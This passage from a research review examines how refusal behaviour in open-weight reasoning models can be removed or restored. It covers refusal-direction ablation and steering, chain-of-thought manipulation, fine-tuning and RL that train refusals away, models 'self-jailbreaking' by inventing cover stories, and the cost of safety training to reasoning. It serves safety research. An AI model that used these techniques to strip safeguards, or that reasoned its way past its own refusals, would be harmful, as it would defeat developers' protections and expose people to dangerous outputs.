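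gpt-oss-20b matters most for the question of RL, and the results for it disagree. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed its refusals while leaving its text coherent. A direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and one computed at the last token of the chain reversed none. A direction averaged over the chain removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the model write incoherent text. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues, who also averaged over the chain, reduced refusals from 93.4% to 3.5% with few unfinished outputs.

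Incoherent text alone probably doesn't explain the low refusal rate that Yamaguchi and colleagues found. Their judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so gibberish should have scored close to 0 and counted as refusal. More likely, the two experiments removed different directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, all from harmful or borderline test sets. This may have isolated refusal better than comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones would. They also screened layers for complete outputs. Nobody has tested both directions on the same prompts, so the disagreement is unresolved.

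The experiments agree more about how edits to gpt-oss fail. Ablating the prompt direction left 40% of outputs unfinished in one experiment, and ablating the average chain direction produced incoherent text in the other. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem from a third experiment, in which steering the larger gpt-oss-120b along its refusal direction made it deliberate endlessly. An outsider may therefore have to search harder for an edit that removes refusals from a gpt-oss model and leaves it usable. One possible reason is deliberative alignment. Another is the mixture-of-experts design of the gpt-oss models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. None of the three smaller reasoning models has this design.

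### Keeping, deleting and rewriting the chain

Ablation at every token changes the activations and the written reasoning together. Yang and colleagues set out to separate them in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the unedited model always refused. Instead of ablating the refusal direction, they steered the model away from refusal at one layer while varying what happened to the chain:

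| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% | The starting point |
| Prompt direction | Original | 39% | Changed activations with the original reasoning still in place |
| End-of-chain direction | Original | 43% | The same, with a direction measured where the chain ends |
| Prompt direction | None | 70% | Changed activations without any written reasoning |
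| Prompt direction | Rewritten under steering | 94% | Changed activations and changed reasoning together |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% | Changed reasoning with normal activations |

When the researchers kept the original chain of thought, the model's earlier reasons for refusing were still in context as it wrote the answer, and steering overcame them in fewer than half the cases. Deleting the chain removed those reasons, and compliance rose to 70%. When the steered model wrote its own chain, the new reasoning favoured compliance. The researchers then turned off the steering but kept this new chain, and the model still answered 48% of the requests, so the text alone could account for about half of the effect.

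Four of these conditions form a two-by-two comparison. The model answered 0 requests with neither change, 39 with steering alone, 48 with the new chain alone, and 94 with both. Even if steering alone and the new chain alone had worked on different requests, they would account for only 87. At least seven requests therefore needed both changes, assuming that neither change ever cancelled the other. The two changes probably worked on some of the same requests, in which case more than seven needed both.

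The study's printed examples suggest why the original chain sometimes failed to prevent compliance. In both examples where steering succeeded with the original chain, that chain already included possible ways to carry out the request, even though the unedited model went on to refuse. Another printed chain also includes them before an ordinary refusal without steering. A chain can therefore contain harmful content even when the final answer is a refusal, and a judge that reads only the final answer will miss that content.

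Yang and colleagues do not report a control with neither a chain nor steering. If deleting the chain was enough to make the model answer some requests, steering accounts for less of the 70%. Deleting the chain can make refusal more or less likely, depending on whether the reasoning in it favours compliance or refusal. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the chain short made poorly aligned models refuse more often, but their test included requests that the models normally answered, whereas Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model normally refused.

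The exact percentages are also uncertain. With 100 requests, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap between 39% and 43% could be due to chance. The steering results come from whichever layer worked best on the same 100 requests, which tends to inflate them. The automatic classifier agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 sample answers, though it was much better than a search for stock phrases, which recognised 36% of the refusals. These problems are far too small to explain the difference between 39% with the original chain and 94% with a new one.

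All of these results come from one distilled model, but there is a little evidence that written reasoning has a similar influence in gpt-oss-20b. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into that model's chain of thought without changing its activations directly. The model refused all 7 harmless requests when the inserted argument was that the request was dangerous. When the argument was that a forbidden request was acceptable, the model answered 6 out of 10 requests that it had always refused, and 5 out of 10 in a repeat. These samples are tiny, but they show that refusals trained partly through RL can also depend on what the chain of thought contains.

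### Why a permanent edit also changes the chain

Yang and colleagues conclude that storing refusal in both the activations and the chain of thought makes reasoning models more resistant to edits of the activations alone. This holds only while the original chain stays fixed, which would require an outsider to generate the chain with the unedited model and then switch to the edited one for the answer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can let the edited model write both. A permanent weight edit affects every token, so it most closely matches the condition in which compliance reached 94%.

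Ablation results for the same model support this. Yamaguchi and colleagues let R1-Distill-Llama-8B write a new chain after the edit, and its refusal rate fell from 38.7% to 0.4%. Steering and ablation change the activations differently, and the two studies used different prompts, but in both cases most refusals disappeared once the edit could affect the chain.

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence that detects the refusal signal in the activations and then suppresses the chain so that nobody can use it to override the refusal. A company could do this on its own servers, but it would not protect a downloaded model, because the user could leave the detector out of the software that runs it. Yang and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt the defence, since steering worked better without a chain than with the original one.

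In the examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, the edited models' chains of thought still include warnings that a request may be illegal or dangerous, followed by a reason to continue. The unedited gpt-oss-20b cites its policy and concludes that it must refuse. After ablation, it treats one request as fiction and another as possibly legitimate research. This fits the evidence from chat models that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, because the edited model can still identify a danger, but doing so is less likely to lead to a refusal.

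Such leftover caution could sometimes lead a model to refuse again partway through its reasoning. This may explain why Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b still gave low-scoring answers about half the time on the hardest prompts after the chain direction was ablated. Neither study repeated the sentence-by-sentence resampling on edited models, which would show whether these refusals form during the reasoning or carry over from the prompt.

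On those 24 prompts, where all four models started from the same point, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.52 after the chain-direction edit and Qwen3-8B scored 0.50. Qwen3-8B received no RL of its own, so these results give no sign that safety RL made refusals harder to ablate. The two R1 distills complied more, at 0.89 and 0.71, but like Qwen3-8B they learned by imitation, so the training method alone can't explain the differences among the four. The comparison included only one RL-trained model, which was more than twice the size of the others, so a real advantage for RL could easily have gone unnoticed.

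## Experiments that train refusals away or back in

Ablation is a single edit, but fine-tuning can continue until a model's refusals change. OpenAI has run the most direct test of such fine-tuning on a model that learned to refuse partly through RL. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, to estimate the most harm an outsider might do with the weights.

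### Reversing the refusals of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took a nearly finished version of the model, which had already gone through deliberative alignment, and added a stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same.

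More RL can therefore remove refusals that RL helped to teach, without visibly harming reasoning. The preserved reasoning fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL disturbs earlier abilities less than SFT does. But the researchers reported only that the refusal rate ended near zero, not how it fell during training, so it is unclear how much training was needed. They also did not compare gpt-oss with a model that had learned the same refusals from SFT alone.

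The cost to an ordinary user is also unclear. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong RL system and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which also had to cover training in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own RL system and deliberately published only an outline of the method. Someone without such a system might have to spend more or find a cheaper way. It is also unclear whether SFT alone would remove the refusals of gpt-oss. Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) found in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek* that SFT can remove an R1 distill's refusals, but that model had learned to refuse by imitation.

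RL can reward compliance only if the model sometimes complies. If a model complies with a certain request in 1% of its attempts, and training samples 16 attempts at a time, the chance that at least one of them complies is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Most groups therefore contain no compliance to learn from. Very consistent refusals should thus resist RL for longer, but those of gpt-oss eventually gave way.

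### Refusals lost during harmless training

People can also remove refusals without meaning to. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes how a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to justify answering a request it would otherwise refuse. When the user makes a plainly harmful request with no cover story, the model invents one, for example by assuming that the user is a security professional testing defences or that the question is hypothetical.

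They compared open reasoning models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters with the models that developers had built them from. The developers had built the reasoning models through further training on subjects such as mathematics and code, which was not meant to affect safety. Some models had received only SFT, including R1 distills and the s1.1 models, which learned to reason from 1,000 examples. Others had received only RL, and one had received both. Each model answered the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and a judge model scored the final answers.

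The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. GPT-5 found at least one self-jailbreaking sentence in the chain of thought in 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so self-jailbreaking can't fully explain the harmful answers.

The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach had the models classify the requests instead of answering them, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

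To explain why the models complied anyway, the researchers computed two directions in the activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They studied s1.1-7B and the Qwen chat model it was fine-tuned from. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the chat model's activations pointed away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. During the chain of thought, self-jailbreaking sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite those sentences so that they no longer excused the request, both scores barely changed. Steering the activations back towards perceived harmfulness made the model refuse more often.

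Reasoning training therefore seems to make the model more willing to comply before it writes anything, and the model then justifies complying in its chain of thought. A repair tested by Yong and Bach supports this account. When they retrained the model with 50 safety examples mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but these no longer led to harmful answers.

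The rates of 60% to 95% are probably somewhat too high. The researchers limited each chain of thought to 500 tokens, which may have stopped some models before they reached a reason to refuse, and they counted even mildly harmful answers as failures.

### How general the loss is

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses, which they call reasoning-induced misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on mathematics and measured how often each gave harmful answers. On average, the rate rose by about 1 percentage point after training on direct calculations and by about 5 points after training on multi-step word problems. The effect of the word problems ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 14 points.

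In a control experiment, the models saw the same problem text but copied earlier information instead of reasoning about it. The harmful rate changed by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for training with reasoning, so seeing mathematical text alone did not cause the increase.

The style of reasoning also mattered. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of reasoning examples in two ways. One version took shortcuts, such as seeking to confirm a first idea without checking it, and the other avoided them. Training on the shortcuts made all eight models more harmful. Training on the careful version made five of them less harmful but raised Mixtral's harmful rate by 29 points, so shortcuts can't fully explain the effect.

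Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned several models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Harmful answers rose from 10% to 20% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13% to 25% in Qwen2.5-7B, but they did not reproduce the effect in the 14-billion-parameter version or in two models from other families. They counted the effect only if safety fell while reasoning held, so a model that became less safe would not count if its reasoning also got worse.

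In the two affected models, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This agrees with the results for s1.1, where the model still recognised harmful requests but this no longer led to refusal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also found that the direction for correct reasoning pointed slightly away from the direction for refusal, with a cosine similarity of about −0.13. When they trained without any safety examples but penalised movement along the refusal direction, both models kept their safety and their reasoning scores.

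RL for reasoning does not always weaken refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested released versions of OLMo 3, an open model family with several versions trained by RL directly from one base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one benchmark. The figure was 35.1% after RL on mathematics, 10.3% after RL on following instructions and 55.7% after RL on general tasks. These versions all had RL but also differed in their training data, so the rewards and data evidently mattered a great deal.

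Some of the difference between chat and reasoning models appears without any change to the weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching on the chain of thought in four small Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Yan and colleagues found a larger gap in Qwen3-32B, where harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning on refusals fairly therefore requires testing the model in the same mode before and after.

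### The safety tax

Developers can restore lost refusals with more training, but this may damage the reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave the cost its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the model pays a safety tax whenever Δ is negative.

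Huang and colleagues measured the tax in s1.1-32B, using SFT on 1,000 safety examples from either of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request comes with a short, fixed chain of thought and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, the chains are longer and come from a reasoning model in the R1 family. The reasoning score is an average over competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions:

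| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also improved safety less. In LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the science score from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers. A 32-billion-parameter R1 distill lost only 1 point in science, though it also became only slightly safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related model.

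### Smaller updates, rewards and self-written examples

One remedy is to change less of the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three R1 distills on DirectRefusal, either updating all the weights or training only a small LoRA add-on. Full fine-tuning of the largest distill spread the weight changes over many directions, with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 add-on made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level.

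Their explanation is that refusal needs only a few directions, while reasoning uses many. In a simplified model, they find that

loss of the original ability ∝ (rank beyond what the new task needs) / (number of dimensions the original ability uses)

If refusal needs rank 1 and the LoRA add-on has rank 5, the excess is 4. An ability that uses 1,000 dimensions then loses a tenth as much as one that uses 100. The theory also predicts that LoRA helps less when the ability to preserve is simpler, and the researchers found no benefit when they safety-trained an ordinary instruction-following model with LoRA. But they measured safety only on harmful requests, and a model trained only on refusals may also start refusing harmless ones.

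*Beyond SFT* tried another remedy, training reasoning models with RL that rewarded the chain of thought and answer together. It used the same prompts as STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning based on written policies. In a 7-billion-parameter R1 distill, RL raised the score on one safety test from 0.37 to 0.78 and accuracy on AIME 2024 from 46.3% to 49.5%. SFT on STAR-1 did almost as well, with a safety score of 0.76 and 46.9% on AIME. SFT on SafeChain left the safety score at 0.37 and reduced AIME accuracy to 42.6%. The choice of examples therefore made much more difference than the choice between RL and SFT on STAR-1.

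RL doesn't always help, either. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO. Its rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed (from 15.4% to 15.2%), while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. They had more success with an evolutionary method, which tries random changes to the weights, favours those that score well and pulls the model back towards its starting point. This reduced unsafe outputs to 9.9% and left mathematics accuracy at 92.5%. They trained each version only once and gave GRPO different data, so the comparison between the methods is only rough.

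*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes its own safety examples. The researchers tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They record its reasoning and answer, and discard any output that a separate safety classifier rejects. They then fine-tune the model to produce the remaining outputs without the instruction, and also train it on its own answers to harmless requests.

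The instruction matters because filtering alone selects the wrong prompts. Lee and colleagues tested a version without the instruction, which kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The data then consists mostly of requests that the model already handles well, and this version did not make Qwen3-8B any safer.

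The table compares ThinkSafe with three other datasets in the same study, which used LoRA throughout. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful answers on three tests, "refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused, and "reasoning" is the average score on four benchmarks.

| Safety data | 8B R1 distill: harmful | Refused | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Refused | Reasoning |
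|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

ThinkSafe preserved reasoning in both models and caused few needless refusals. In the R1 distill, STAR-1 prevented more harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by about 3 points. DirectRefusal made both models refuse many harmless prompts, even with LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman would not have detected this problem.

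Safety training did not reduce Qwen3-8B's reasoning performance with any dataset, but its apparent gains may partly reflect the test conditions. Before safety training, it scored only 50.7% on the science benchmark in this study, compared with 59.5% in *Beyond SFT*, which allowed up to 32,000 tokens. ThinkSafe may also have had an advantage in the safety scores, because the same classifier filtered its training data and judged the harmful answers.

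Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model. ThinkSafe scored 29.7% and GRPO 37.0% on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals, where lower is better. GRPO kept slightly more reasoning ability (45.7% against 44.0%) but took 21 hours, while ThinkSafe took 3.

### Whether borrowed reasoning causes the loss

The success of self-written data suggests that the safety tax comes from making a model imitate someone else's reasoning. Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let p be the model's original distribution of answers, α the share of them that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of only those that pass. For any training data r made up of answers that pass,

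KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The first term is the divergence needed to make the model safe. The second is the extra divergence from training on answers unlike the model's own, and it is zero only if r equals p⁺. In the earlier example of a model that refused 30% of the time in one wording and 10% in another, α is 0.4. Training only on the rarer wording gives a divergence of 2.30, of which 0.92 is unavoidable and ln 4, or 1.39, is extra. Telling the model to refuse changes the wording of its refusals somewhat, so ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum exactly.

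In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B rewrite, in its own words, the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each original and each rewritten dataset. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning score was 57.8%.

| Dataset | After original text | After rewritten text | Share of the loss avoided |
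|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Rewriting helped every time and had little effect on safety. Besides changing the source of the text, it presumably replaced the one fixed chain of thought that DirectRefusal repeats with many different ones. The improvement was smallest for STAR-1, whose reasoning was already specific to each request. Some of the benefit may therefore come from variety and relevance, which Zhang and colleagues also found to affect how long refusals last.

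In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill on text the other had written. Both lost reasoning ability, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. The two models are similar in size, so a more powerful teacher can't be the explanation.

Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always lower reasoning scores, though. Qwen3-1.7B predicted STAR-1's text much less accurately than its own safety data, but training on STAR-1 left its reasoning score almost unchanged, at 65.0% compared with 64.9% before. Self-written text can also do harm if it leaves out the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals in ThinkSafe's data, the 8-billion-parameter R1 distill's reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model also became less safe.

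The source of the traces is therefore an important part of the explanation, but the format of the examples and the size of the update also matter. All three can affect how far training moves the model's outputs from the original ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicts forgetting well. A more complete test would measure it on reasoning problems for each combination of dataset and update size.

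### What later training does to an ablated model

Refusals can also come back after an edit has removed them. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ablated refusal in the weights of five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They then used general-purpose data to train one copy of each model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the outputs. Only one of the five, Qwen3-14B, can write long chains of thought.

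| Model | Refused originally | After ablation | After later SFT | After later RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Glass and colleagues measured how much of the edit's effect survived by dividing the remaining fall in refusals by the original fall. For Qwen3-14B after SFT, (99 − 86)/(99 − 12), or 15%, of the effect survived. On average, ablation kept 31% of its effect after SFT and 98% after RLHF.

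The results probably differed because the training signals did. About 0.1% of the SFT examples contained an explicit refusal, so the model repeatedly trained on the text of refusals. The RLHF data had a similar share of harmful prompts but no refusals to copy. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but an ablated model rarely wrote a refusal that could score higher. The two runs also used different datasets and settings, so they do not show that RLHF generally restores fewer refusals than SFT, and the researchers warn against comparing the methods directly.

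If 100 of every 100,000 training prompts are harmful, SFT provides up to 100 refusals. During RL, a model that refuses 6% of harmful prompts, the average after ablation, would write only about 6. Low scores for harmful answers still discourage those particular answers, but they give the model little indication of what to write instead. In OpenAI's experiment, RL changed refusals almost completely because the reward targeted them directly.

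Glass and colleagues also edited the same models to shorten their answers. On average, 73% of this edit's effect remained after SFT, even though SFT changed all the weights. Few examples in the SFT data directly opposed short answers, so this result also suggests that later training undoes an edit mainly when the training works against the edited behaviour.

The edit stayed in the weights even when refusals returned. Later training reversed at most 0.79% of it, so the models must have produced refusals in some other way. The researchers suspect that ablating the original direction again would not remove these new refusals, but they have not tested this. An outsider could still compute a new refusal direction from the retrained model.

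### Removal and restoration compared

Both removing and restoring refusals can take very few examples. Qi and colleagues removed most of a chat model's refusals with 100 harmful examples, and Xie and colleagues found that 10 safety examples could make s1.1-7B refuse effectively again. The models and tests differ too much to show which direction is easier. A plausible reason that so few examples are enough in both cases is that training only has to change how the model uses abilities it already has. A model that refuses often still has the knowledge to answer, and one that has stopped refusing often still recognises harmful requests.

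OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b without a visible loss in reasoning, while s1.1-32B lost about half its reasoning score when training on DirectRefusal restored its refusals. The method and data may account for the whole difference, because OpenAI used RL on the model's own outputs and the other experiment used SFT on stock text. ThinkSafe shows that restoring refusals can reduce reasoning very little when the model writes its own examples. A fair comparison would have to use the same method in both directions on the same model.

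Restoring refusals takes more precision than removing them. Someone who wants a model to answer everything doesn't have to distinguish between requests, but a developer restoring safety has to make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer the rest. After DirectRefusal, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 84% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

Values may not be as easy as refusals to change in both directions. None of these experiments replaced one political position with another, as the company Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek-R1 to make R1 1776. Ten examples can bring back a refusal that a model has already learned, but they may not be enough to teach it a different account of a historical event.

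## Comparisons of older and newer model releases

If large-scale RL made refusals more durable, recent open models might be harder to edit than older ones, because they are more often trained with it. Young quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the widely used abliteration tool Heretic, as writing that standard abliteration usually works easily on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Weidmann wrote this when he proposed a new editing method for the tool, and he has published no systematic comparison to support it.

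### Five pairs of releases

Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters and come from Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. The fifth pair is also from Qwen but is smaller, with 7 billion parameters in the older model and 4 billion in the newer one.

He edited every model with three directional methods, which differ in how many directions they remove and how they limit side effects. He also edited every model with Weidmann's optimisation-based method, which does not assume a single direction, and the small pair with a fourth directional method. For each model and method, a program tried 100 edits. Among those with an average KL divergence of at most 0.1 at the first token of harmless answers, it kept the one that left the fewest refusals.

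A common cap on divergence matters because edits can differ greatly in how much they disturb a model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that one tool's edits had divergences from 0.043 to 1.646, depending on the model. An edit at the top of that range may damage the model much more than one at the bottom, even if both produce the same low refusal rate.

In the newer study, Young gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. WildGuard, an automatic judge also not used in the search, decided which answers were refusals. The table gives the refusal rates of the older and newer model in each pair, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The directional figures are averages over the methods.

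| Pair | Before editing | After directional methods | After the optimisation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% (+13) | 31% → 42% (+11) | 6% → 40% (+34) |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% (+1) | 61% → 66% (+5) | 27% → 1% (−26) |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% (+1) | 21% → 58% (+37) | 13% → 11% (−2) |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | 56% → 74% (+18) | 14% → 13% (−1) | 5% → 4% (−1) |
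| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 88% (+16) | 25% → 42% (+17) | 5% → 19% (+14) |

Weidmann's account fits the OLMo pair best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but the directional methods left far more refusals in the newer one, while his method worked on both. In the Qwen pair, his method's effectiveness fell more from the older model to the newer one than the directional methods' did. In the Mistral pair, neither kind of method was less effective on the newer model.

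The averages hide large differences between the directional methods. One method left 4% of refusals in OLMo-2 and 65% in Olmo-3.1, whereas another left 27% and 42%. On Gemma-4-31B, the optimisation-based method removed nearly all refusals, but the simplest method, which ablates the ordinary refusal direction, had no useful effect. Testing only the simplest method would have wrongly suggested that the model resists editing.

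### Why only one increase stands out

The search for an edit involves random choices, so repeating it produces a different edit. Young repeated it for all ten combinations of model and method in the small pair, and the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. In the repeat, the optimisation-based method left the same share of refusals in both models, so the 14-point increase in the table disappeared.

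He estimated from these repeats that the refusal rate of one edited model has a standard deviation of 9.2 points from run to run. The difference between two models edited with a single method then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, and must exceed roughly 25 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Averaging over three methods lowers that threshold to about 15 points. The OLMo increase of 37 points is well above the relevant threshold, as are the small pair's directional increase and the Qwen increase under the optimisation-based method. The Gemma decrease only just exceeds it.

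This calculation assumes that results vary equally at every refusal rate, but a model that refuses almost nothing has much less room to vary than one that refuses half the prompts. Young therefore tried a second estimate, in which the standard deviation is about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% but only half a point at 0.6%. The 95% interval for the OLMo increase then runs from about 10 to 64 points, but the intervals for the other three changes now include zero. Both estimates fit the ten repeats about equally well, and only the OLMo increase exceeds run-to-run variation under both.

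Young ran each search on the larger models only once, so even that finding depends on the assumption that their results vary as much as those of the two small Qwen models. If the true variation is at the top of its plausible range, the OLMo increase also fails the second test.

### Allowing for how much each model refused at first

Before any editing, three of the newer models refused considerably more than their predecessors. To allow for this, Young subtracted the difference in refusals between the unedited models from the difference between the edited ones.

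Suppose editing reduces an older model's refusal rate from 60% to 10% and a newer model's from 80% to 25%. After editing, the newer model's rate is 15 points higher, but it started 20 points higher, so the adjusted difference is −5 points. By this measure, the newer model is slightly easier to edit. But if the edited models refuse only prompts they refused before, the newer one keeps 31% of its original refusals and the older one 17%, which makes the newer one look more resistant.

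The two measures agree about OLMo under the directional methods, with an adjusted increase of 36 points and a 43-point rise in the share of original refusals that survived. The adjusted changes were −2 points in the larger Qwen pair, +1 in the small one and +4 in Gemma. In Mistral the adjusted change was −19 points, but this is weak evidence about resistance. Editing left both Mistral models with few refusals, so little of the original 18-point gap between them could remain. The share of refusals that survived changed by less than 7 points in Mistral, Gemma and the larger Qwen pair. In the small Qwen pair it rose by 13.5 points, which was within run-to-run variation.

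### How prompts and search limits affect the result

Young took 772 of his prompts from public test sets and 200 from his own collection of requests for malicious code. After directional editing, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests but 7 points lower on the public prompts. Whether the newer Gemma model refused more overall therefore depended on the mix of prompts. The newer OLMo model refused more of both kinds, by 45 points on the public prompts and 5 on the code requests.

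The choice of judge made less difference to the OLMo result. The increase was 32 points with a second automatic judge, compared with 37 with the first. The check was useful because OLMo's developer also made WildGuard and trained both OLMo models on some of WildGuard's training prompts. But nobody compared either judge with human labels on the edited models.

Young's results also depend on the limits placed on the search. A publicly shared edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the same prompts, compared with 11% for the best of Young's edits. It changed the model's outputs more, but its average score on five benchmarks stayed within a point of the original's. The edited version of Qwen3.8-27B that refused least showed a similar pattern, with a refusal rate of 1.4% compared with 14%. Young's figures measure how many refusals remain after a fixed amount of searching, with a strict cap on how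 much the outputs can change. Someone who searches longer or accepts a larger change may remove most of the remaining refusals.

### Whether release date can stand in for RL

Young tested all ten models with the chain of thought switched off and had each write one answer of up to 512 tokens to each prompt. The chat formats of the two newer Qwen models open a chain of thought by default, so he had the software close it before the model wrote anything. The study therefore cannot show whether an edited model would have reasoned its way back to a refusal, and that possibility is the main reason to expect reasoning models to be more durable.

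Young also does not report how much RL each model received or what it rewarded. The older models are unlikely to be a comparison group without RL, because developers released four of the five in 2024, when reinforcement learning from human feedback was already common for chat models. A newer model may also have had more RL than its predecessor but no more RL for safety. The OLMo 3 results from Latif and colleagues show that RL for other purposes can make a model either safer or less safe.

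The results don't suggest that training on long reasoning caused the increases either. The clearest increase was in the OLMo pair, but Young used the instruction-following version of Olmo-3.1, which does not open a chain of thought by default. The two newer Qwen models do open one by default, but their increases under directional methods were about as large as the differences between the unedited models.

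Release date is therefore a poor proxy for RL training. A better test would apply the same edits to the OLMo 3 versions that developers trained from one base model with different kinds of RL. This would hold the architecture and pre-training fixed, although the versions would still have to refuse equally often before the edits.

### Other reasons a newer model might resist

Architecture is one possible explanation. In the Gemma and OLMo models, each layer multiplies every coordinate of its output by a separate learned factor before adding it to the running activation. This can bring back part of a direction that an edit has removed. If the removed direction r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), an edited output of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along it. Multiplying the coordinates by 1 and 2 gives (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r̂.

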